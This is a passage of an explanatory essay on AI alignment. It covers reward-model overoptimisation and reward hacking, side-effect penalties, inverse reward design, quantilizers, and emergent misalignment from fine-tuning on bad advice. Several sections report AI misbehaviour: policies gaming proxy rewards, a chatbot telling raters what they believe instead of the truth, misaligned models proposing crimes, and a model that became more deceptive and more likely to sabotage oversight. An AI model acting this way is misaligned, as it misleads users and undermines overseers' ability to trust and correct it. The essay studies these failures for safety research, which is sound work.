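The problem remains even when the reward model's scores correlate highly with true value. Suppose the ordinary rounds in the data are worth between 0 and 4 points, spread evenly, and one round in a thousand uses the shortcut. The correlation is then 0.99, yet a robot that always takes the shortcut raises its average score from 2 to 6 while lowering true value from 2 to 1. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this kind of comparison to define reward hacking. A policy hacks a proxy if it does better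 than a chosen reference policy on the proxy but worse in true value. Marklund and colleagues note two limits to this definition. The reference policy may itself be very good, so doing worse than it isn't always harmful, and comparison with a single reference point can't distinguish a slight loss from a disaster.

### Measured overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this divergence appears in language models. The study would have needed a very large number of human labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label comparisons, and trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. They did this with both reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps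 the one the proxy scores highest.

They found that the gold score rises at first and later falls, even as the proxy score keeps rising. To measure how far optimisation has gone, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K, which is zero for the original model and grows as the new policy's reply probabilities move away from the original ones. If d is the square root of K, the gain in the gold score after reinforcement learning follows

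$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The gain peaks when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and disappears when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta$. On this curve, a developer who pushed the divergence to about 7.4 times its best value would lose everything the training had gained.

Some later methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgments of the replies replace the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that weaker models learn cruder proxies for quality.

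In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a clear rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, which neither previous paper gave. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 replies for each. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

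These returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the divergence would require roughly squaring that number. Their supporting theorem assumes that the qualities of different replies are independent, so a label gives no information about replies outside the data. Real reward models do generalise, and the experiments tested them on new prompts. The close fit is therefore good evidence for the curve but weaker evidence for their explanation of it.

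In all these experiments, overoptimisation means that a chat model gives worse replies than it could have. A list of 8,192 ordinary replies is unlikely to contain anything catastrophic, however badly a reward model ranks them. The gold model is also a model, so the experiments can't measure harm that it doesn't detect. They confirm that the gap between proxy and true value grows under optimisation, but provide little evidence about how large the loss would be for a system with more dangerous options.

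### Whether training produces harmful errors

Cross and colleagues' proofs put the error exactly where it does most damage, and optimists reply that training has no tendency to do this. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*, questions whether small errors in learned values would be disastrous at all. We can test the idea with a simple model. Suppose a system chooses among a million outcomes whose true values follow a bell curve, and it picks the one with the highest score:

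| Errors in the scores | Average share of the possible gain that the system achieves |
| --- | --- |
| Random, typically a tenth as large as the differences in true value | 99.5% |
| Random, typically as large as the differences in true value | 71% |
| None, except that one random outcome is enormously overrated | 0% |

The gain here is how far true value exceeds that of an average outcome. The random errors in the first two rows follow a bell curve and are independent of true value, so searching more outcomes never makes people worse off on average. The optimists are therefore right that small errors of this kind are mostly harmless, even under strong optimisation. But the true score did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so real reward models evidently make some errors that are larger, or more concentrated among high-scoring replies, than those in the first two rows.

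In the last row, a single error eliminates the whole gain, even though no one chose the error to produce the worst outcome. The system ends up with a random outcome, which could be mild or severe depending on its options. A robot choosing between delivery rounds would get an average round, while a system that could rearrange a city might leave rubble, as in the Minecraft example.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy go further in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), giving conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe. The objective avoids this only if it contains enough information about what people want. Their lower bound on that information, in bits, is

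$$\frac{1}{p} \times D(v \,\|\, u)$$

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The safety threshold is v, and u is slightly above the value that people would get from an agent with an unrelated goal. D measures how far apart v and u are. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about people's values. InstructGPT's contractors produced at most about 1.2 million comparisons, each of which carries at most one bit.

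The bound depends on the assumption that each outcome's value is independent of the others, so learning that one broken vase is bad provides no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes, so that the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the required information would still be enormous, because groups of similar outcomes may be no easier to reach than single ones. But if one group contained all the rounds in which nobody gets hurt, a competent robot could almost always reach it, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to a few bits. The dispute is therefore about how well judgements generalise, which the theorem alone can't settle.

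Optimists also point out that developers can limit how much they optimise. Developers already penalise language models for drifting from their starting point, and the measured curves have a peak at which a developer could stop. Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information designers supply, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation leave people better off than an uninformed policy would, as long as some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. Like Cross and colleagues' theorems, it shows only that a suitable proxy exists.

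Developers can't easily tell when to stop optimising, because the proxy score keeps rising after true value peaks. They have to find the peak from separate evidence of true value, which is scarcest in unfamiliar cases. Stopping early also gives up some of what a more capable system could achieve, so developers under competitive pressure have a reason to continue. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation directly, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the better options instead of taking the best.

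The optimists' other argument is that the concepts behind human values no longer seem hard to learn. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that a designer would have to list every component of value and would forget one. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) points out that language models can already judge well what people value. A model trained on a lot of text about boredom, friendship and real achievement is unlikely to leave them out by accident, and developers can use its judgements as labels.

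One reply is that a concept can be accurate on ordinary cases and fail under optimisation. *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) showed this for image classifiers. The networks recognised ordinary pictures well, but they also classified unrecognisable images, produced by optimisation, with high confidence. The result shows that accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't establish that a concept is safe to maximise, though today's models are far better and may not fail in the same way.

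A more basic reply is that knowing what people value is different from acting on it, as the unconnected moral classifier in the text adventures showed. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online introduction to AI alignment, describes how training could connect a system's choices to the wrong concept. Suppose a chatbot knows both what is true and what its rater believes, and the rater is wrong about 5% of questions. If the rater rewards answers that sound right to them, an honest policy earns the reward 95% of the time, while a policy of saying what the rater believes earns it every time. The two policies are about equally simple, so training favours the second even though the chatbot understands honesty. More accurate raters would shrink this advantage, but according to the essay, a more capable system would probably get better at predicting the remaining mistakes.

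The essay's example is a system that starts with no values and learns them entirely from reward. Language models start from human text, which the essay says probably explains much of why current ones are "mostly nice". But it leaves open how long that will last, because the starting point may matter less as developers add more reinforcement learning. If so, the same small error in a reward model could be fairly harmless after light training but much more dangerous after heavy training.

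## How a system can act where its values are unspecified

When the delivery robot reaches a situation that nobody has judged, it must still choose an action, even if that action is standing still. In the earlier choice between two routes, the careful route scores 4 points and the shortcut scores 6 + w_b, where w_b is the weight on breaking the glass case. The judged rounds fit w_b values of −5, 0 and +3 equally well. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing in such situations, each combining an algorithm with an assumption that replaces the missing judgements. A rule that handles the glass case well may still fail when the fire alarm rings, which never happens in the robot's recordings.

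### Leaving things as they are

If the building is already roughly as people want it, the robot should change as little as its task allows. Designers can build this in by subtracting a penalty from the task reward r:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here s is the state the robot's action produces, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

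Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the difference by what the robot can no longer bring about:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't. Suppose the robot can stand in 10 places and the building has three glass cases, each intact or broken, which makes 80 states. After one breakage, the robot can't reach the 40 states in which that case is intact, so d is 0.5. Pushing a chair aside adds no penalty, because the robot can push it back. With β at 10, the shortcut scores 6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1, so the robot takes the careful route even though no one has told it anything about glass.

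A second breakage adds only 0.25 to d, and a third adds 0.125. Once two cases are broken, breaking the last one loses the robot 1.25 points but avoids a loss of 2, so the robot breaks it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but learning those weights would take more human judgements.

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designers pick some auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with human values, and penalise actions that change how well the robot could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the robot's reward as

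$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

where Q_i(s, a) is the most the robot could still earn on auxiliary goal i after action a, ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of goals and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Both methods depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the state in which the robot started work, the robot has a reason to stop people from opening their parcels, since opening a parcel is irreversible. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with this baseline took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be if the robot had never acted, the robot may deliver a parcel, collect the reward and carry the parcel back. In the corresponding test, an agent took a vase off a belt to earn a reward, then put it back on the belt to break.

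The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing at the latest step only. Both penalties avoided these failures when they used this baseline. But suppose the robot opens a door, and the draught will knock over a vase unless the robot closes it again. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase when the door opens, whether or not the robot then closes it, so the robot has no reason to close it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline encourages the robot to close the door without also encouraging it to take back the parcel.

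The strength of the penalty, β, is also hard to set. Krakovna and colleagues chose the value that gave the best results on the designers' true preferences, but designers of a partial specification lack that information. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that the useful range may be narrow, so designers who start with a strong penalty and lower it in steps could go straight from a robot that won't move to one that does damage.

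Turner and colleagues tested their method in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and its reward ignores fragile green patterns nearby. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the puzzles, describes side effects as a large and unsolved problem. Turner and colleagues didn't pick an auxiliary goal that would protect the green cells. They let the agent wander at random, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The table compares the result with an agent that had no penalty:

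| Task | Reward | Damage to green patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns in still surroundings | Higher | 28% as much |
| Remove patterns in still surroundings | About the same | About 75% as much |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% as much |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as much |

They suspect that destroying a pattern reduces how well the agent could do on almost any goal, which would explain why one arbitrary goal was enough. A cruder penalty on every difference from the starting grid sometimes protected the green cells better when the surroundings were static, but it usually left the agent with no reward when new cells kept appearing. With a strong enough penalty, the agent using attainable utility preservation stopped moving too.

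These results are encouraging for penalties in complicated worlds, though the main comparison tested agents on their training levels. The damage score compares the final grid with the grid that would have developed if the agent had done nothing. SafeLife is therefore built on the assumption that leaving things alone is right, so it can't be used to test what happens when that assumption is wrong.

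Inaction can be disastrous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give the example of a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. If the delivery robot is parked across a fire exit when the alarm rings, it incurs no penalty for staying there. A harmful baseline can also leave other harm unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash that would spill the coffee anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Designers could choose a better default, such as following the road or pulling over to the wall, but then they have to judge the situation in advance.

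The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is good or bad. In another example from Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, a system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it produces. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the strength of the penalty can't fix this, because the system needs information about which waste is harmful.

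### Reading the building as evidence

Leaving things alone often works because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and his co-authors treat that arrangement as evidence about what people want. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers what people might have done before the robot arrived. In outline, the probability of a reward function w, given the state s₀ that the robot finds, is

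$$P(w \mid s_0) \propto P(w) \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid w)$$

Suppose the robot finds the glass case intact beside a busy corridor after 300 working days. If people didn't care about the case, there would be a 1% chance each day that someone broke it, and a 5% chance that it survived that long. If they did care, the daily chance of breakage would be 0.01%, and the chance of survival would be 97%. A robot that began with even odds should be 95% confident that people care. If the owners installed the case yesterday, the same calculation gives 50.2%, so the intact glass is almost no evidence.

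This method can also give the robot a reason to act, since an arrangement may reveal tasks that people keep doing. It can protect things whose value isn't obvious, too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can infer from a spotless carpet that people have been walking around it.

The inference needs a good model of how people behave. A box may have blocked a fire door for months because nobody noticed it, and a lift may still be broken because there is no money to repair it. A robot that treats every lasting arrangement as a choice would preserve both. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating wants from mistakes therefore applies here too, and it is harder because the robot didn't see the behaviour.

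Simulating every possible past is feasible only in small worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained networks to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. In a physics simulator, their system reproduced a skill after seeing a single state, but that state came from an optimal policy for the skill, so it had none of the traces of neglect and accidents found in a real building.

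### Reading the objective as evidence

The designers' own objective is evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a proxy because it produces good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The proxy then reveals what they want there, but much less about what they want elsewhere. With $\tilde{w}$ for the proxy's weights, w for the true weights and $\tilde{M}$ for the training environment, the robot calculates

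$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ lists the average results of following the proxy in training, such as the minutes taken and the objects broken. β now measures how good the designers are at choosing proxies. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies they could have written, so w gains support only if it makes their actual choice look better than the alternatives. P(w) is the probability the robot assigned to w before seeing the proxy.

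If the training building contained no glass, the entry for breakages in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero under every proxy. The weight w_b then has no effect on the exponential or on $\tilde{Z}$, so the robot's beliefs about w_b don't change. Even if the designers gave breakages a weight of 0, the robot should be unsure what they would want in a building with glass.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If −5, 0 and +3 are equally likely, the shortcut averages 5.33 points, and a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use risk-averse planning. They draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the path ξ that does best under the worst of them:

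$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\, w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

where φ(ξ) lists what happens along the path. The shortcut's worst score is 1 and the careful route's is 4, so the robot goes round the glass. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a related policy that favours states whose reward varies little across the plausible weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer trained a robot on a map of dirt and grass, using a proxy reward that didn't cover lava, then sent it to a map that was 5% lava. In simple versions, a robot that took the proxy literally would drive through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably went around it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted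 the proxy directly to those numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into a familiar type, because the classifier could misclassify lava as the target.

A worst-case planner needs a reference point, which brings back the baseline problem. Adding a constant to a reward function normally changes nothing, but here it can change which reward function looks worst. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixed the value of the starting state at zero, the robot tended to stay where it was when unsure. They got the best results by comparing each path with typical behaviour in training, and attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps. If a fire alarm rang, a delivery robot would tend to stand still under the first reference point and do something like its ordinary round under the second, and neither response is reliably right in an evacuation.

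Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid good surprises, steering clear of an unfamiliar pot of gold as it would of lava. Inverse reward design can help with situations absent from training, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it assumes the proxy was right for the training environment. Suppose the training building did contain glass and the proxy sent the robot straight through it. The robot would treat the designers' choice of that proxy as evidence that they didn't mind, even if they had overlooked the glass.

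### Limiting optimisation

A quantilizer departs only to a fixed degree from an existing way of doing the task, which its designers assume is acceptably safe. It does not try to work out the missing values. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her work, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015), uses the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

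To build a q-quantilizer, the designers start with a base distribution D, such as the rounds that human couriers walk. They rank the rounds by proxy score and have the robot pick at random from the top fraction q, with each round as likely, relative to the others, as it was among the couriers. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this safer than maximising, which is that the robot takes any action a with probability at most D(a)/q. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

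$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[c] \le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

The expected harm from the robot is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from the couriers, even if nobody knows what the harm is. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times, so if couriers cause a serious accident once in a million rounds, the robot causes one at most once in 10,000 rounds.

In an earlier example, one round in a thousand used the shortcut, which scored 6 but was worth only 1. The other rounds had accurate scores, spread evenly from 0 to 4. Quantilizers based on those rounds would do as follows:

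| q | Chance of taking the shortcut | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (copies the couriers) | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3.77 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3.68 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.00 |

Carey gives a guarantee for cases like this one, where the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates it. If the couriers lose k points a round on average to things the proxy ignores, the robot's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. In the example, k is 0.005. At q = 0.01, the average proxy score is 4.18, so the guaranteed average true value is 3.68, which is exactly what the robot achieves. At q = 0.1, the guarantee rises to 3.77. No strategy limited to the couriers' actions can guarantee more than a quantilizer with the best q. If the proxy can be wrong in both directions without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

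The limit gives little protection when the base behaviour is unsafe. Suppose couriers prop open a fire door on 2% of their rounds because it saves time. The fastest 1% of rounds may then all involve a propped door, in which case a robot with q = 0.01 would prop one open every time. The bound is 100 times the couriers' rate, or 200%, so it rules nothing out. The designers could delete those rounds from the recordings, but only after someone had judged that propping doors open was wrong. The robot would also have no courier rounds to choose from during an evacuation, because none were recorded in one.

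Designers also have to apply the limit to whole rounds. If the robot quantilizes two successive choices separately, each can multiply a risk by 100, so together they can multiply it by 10,000.

Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, with human play as the base behaviour. Systems trained to maximise the proxy gamed it in all three. For example, a walking robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. The quantilizers did better than them on every task, but clearly beat plain imitation only on the walking task, with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey had only 380 recorded pinball games, so the best 1% gave the quantilizer very little to learn from, about four games.

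### Asking people

A robot can ask about the glass case instead of assuming an answer. Suppose again that the answers −5, 0 and +3 are equally likely. Without asking, a robot that maximises its average score takes the shortcut, for an expected 5.33 points. If it asks first, it takes the careful route for 4 points when the answer is −5, and the shortcut for 6 or 9 points when the answer is 0 or +3, which averages 6.33. Asking therefore adds one point on average, so the robot should ask if interrupting someone lowers the score by less than that. A cautious robot would take the careful route without asking, so asking adds 2.33 points to its average. Asking about a vase that isn't on either route adds nothing, however unsure the robot is about vases.

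*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) applies this approach to objectives. The designers choose the best of a few candidate reward functions, and the robot updates its beliefs after each choice. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans propose using a side-effect penalty to decide when to ask. If the robot predicted a large change, it would consult someone rather than give up the action, which would help when the task conflicts with the penalty.

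A robot can ask for guidance only if it recognises that it has something to ask. Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that uncertainty about a person's goals gives a robot a reason to seek supervision. He also finds that a robot that follows orders but has an incomplete model of what the person cares about can keep making suboptimal choices indefinitely. If the delivery robot's model doesn't represent fire doors, the robot will never be unsure about them, so it won't ask. When the alarm rings, the owners may also be on the stairs and unable to reply.

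### Revising the objective as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy can cause unlimited harm, and that two remedies can help. One is to prevent the robot from changing the attributes the proxy omits. If the proxy agrees with the true value function while those attributes stay at their present levels, then every gain in the proxy is a real gain.

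Holding unlisted attributes at their starting values can prevent any improvement, as in the content feed described earlier. The feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Holding the last two at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of resources, and revenue and engagement already use the other 2, so true value stays at 16 when it could be 20. The robot would also have to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is difficult.

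Their other remedy is to let people replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This requires the robot to be efficient, meaning that it could not do as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and no attribute more. Otherwise it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react, and the policy with the best guaranteed outcome is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also be slow enough that, between updates, it stays within the region where gains in the proxy are still gains in true value. If the owners review complaints once a week, a robot that can fill every corridor with parcels in a day is too fast.

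Under these conditions, people should include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of resources. For the feed, these are initially revenue and engagement, and improvement is guaranteed until all four attributes reach 5. But the guarantee fails if more attributes tie for the highest sensitivity than the proxy can include. Suppose the proxy can include two attributes, and the feed starts with 1 unit of everything except well-being, which is at 9.85. The other three attributes are equally sensitive, so no pair is more sensitive than the rest, and the theorem does not guarantee improvement.

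Combining the remedies solves this. At each update, people put the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the robot holds the others fixed. If it finishes each trade before the next update, the feed develops as follows:

| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.85 | 12.85 |
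| Revenue and well-being | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Engagement and well-being | 7 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 18 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best feasible state, as long as trade-offs between attributes have a suitably regular shape. The weak point is that the proxy now has to include well-being, which the designers originally left out because it was so hard to measure. People also have to know how much well-being matters at every update.

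### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it presupposes | What useful action it forgoes | Trials on language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side-effect penalty | Inaction is safe, and large changes are usually bad | Large improvements, and rescues when inaction does harm | None among the tests above, which used grid worlds and SafeLife |
| Inference from existing arrangements | People chose what the robot finds | Repairing neglect that looks deliberate | None among the tests above, which used simulations |
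| Inverse reward design with risk aversion | The proxy was right for the training environment | Anything unfamiliar, including good surprises | Only of a related penalty on uncertain scores |
| Quantilizer | The base behaviour is safe enough to multiply its risks by 1/q | Plans better than any in the base behaviour | Of close relatives, such as best-of-n |
| Asking people | The robot knows when it is unsure, and someone can answer in time | Whatever can't wait for an answer | Yes, as human comparisons of replies |
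| Revising the proxy, with or without fixed attributes | People can track the omitted attributes, and the robot is efficient and slow | Fast progress, and trades that involve fixed attributes | Only informally, when developers retrain on new feedback |

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies, closely resembles a quantilizer. It chooses only from those n replies, so no reply becomes more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

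The usual penalty on a language model's drift from its starting point is weaker than a quantilizer in this respect, because it limits an average rather than every individual probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a Kullback-Leibler divergence from its base of at most ln 100, or about 4.6. If an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance under the base, another policy with the same divergence could produce it 38% of the time, while the quantilizer would produce it at most 0.01% of the time. But a contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

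Recent work tries to make best-of-n less sensitive to overrated replies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a soft version, which is more likely to choose high-scoring replies but doesn't always take the top one. A single setting adjusts it between a random choice among the n replies and ordinary best-of-n, and the paper defines a "hacking threshold" for how strongly to favour high scores.

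*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of replies whose reward estimate is uncertain, an approach that resembles risk-averse planning. The experiments use mathematics and reasoning problems with checkable answers, so they test whether caution helps a model find correct replies, not whether it prevents harms that nobody specified.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies a case closer to the delivery robot, because these models turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. The researchers scored 75 candidate actions for both safety and progress on the task. Without any selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. The better soft settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain. No setting gave both the most safe completions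 and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error. To choose a good setting, designers would need to know what kind of errors their scores contain, which they usually don't know for unjudged cases.

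## How language models extend partial training to new domains

If nobody has judged what a delivery robot should do during a fire alarm, its reward model has to extrapolate from judgements about parcels and broken mugs. A language model has been trained on many accounts of evacuations, including what sensible, careless and malicious people do in them. It can therefore produce several detailed answers even if its developers have never judged such a case, and their judgements about other cases could affect which answer it gives.

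### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) turn this idea into a general hypothesis in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate the characters in text by learning to predict it. In a forum version of the paper, they compare the model to an actor or author with a vast repertoire. Later training brings out and refines one character, the Assistant, whom users talk to. On this view, developers need to supply enough evidence to pick out a character who already has the values they want, rather than teach the Assistant each value separately.

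A small calculation shows how little evidence that might take. Suppose a model could be writing as any of three car advisers, and its training examples all contain bad advice about brakes and oil:

| Adviser | Probability at the start | Chance of giving such advice | After 1 example | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | 98.9% | 1% | 63% | 0.05% | Almost 0% |
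| Clumsy | 1% | 50% | 32% | 63% | 3% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 90% | 6% | 37% | 97% |

Training doesn't perform this calculation, but it may have a similar effect. None of the ten examples mentions crime, but together they suggest someone who would probably give criminal advice too.

The result depends on which advisers are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth who is malicious about cars but decent about everything else. This adviser also starts with a probability of 0.1% and has a 90% chance of giving bad advice about cars. After ten examples, the two malicious advisers have a probability of about 49% each. More car advice would never separate them, which is the identifiability problem again. The model's behaviour outside cars would therefore depend on the advisers' prior probabilities, which come from its training on human text.

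If the hypothesis is right, training a model in one domain should change its behaviour in others, for better or worse. The change should depend on what an act implies about the character who does it, and it should involve concepts the model formed while learning to predict text.

### How bad advice spreads

Jan Betley and co-authors reported the best-known evidence that language models extend partial training to new domains in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had safety training, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

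In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each kind, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

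Training on wrong answers from any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which was often so absurd that the models learned to joke. The rate of misalignment varies with the model, the data and the grader. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and co-authors in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Those figures come from Betley's graders, which were more lenient than OpenAI's.

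Damage to the model's safety training can't fully explain the effect. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on the misalignment test because of problems in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the model was just copying malice hidden in the wording of the examples. They used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer it wrote, but it still became broadly misaligned. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because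 the model already represents it. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or a character called AntiGPT.

Mixed with good answers, subtly wrong health advice caused some misalignment when it made up 25% of the training data, but insecure code had to make up 75%. The misalignment was easy to reverse. A model trained on insecure code scored 0.1% on the main misalignment test after retraining on 120 examples of secure code, and 0.5% after retraining on 120 correct health answers instead. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained after longer retraining. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

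### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on text like GPT-4o's pretraining data, so that its features would reflect concepts the model had learned before fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they selected the thousand whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, then amplified each one to see how it changed the model's answers.

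The most influential feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misalignment appeared in the answers. Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning strengthens such characters because they make the bad answers more likely, and that this also brings out the characters' other behaviour.

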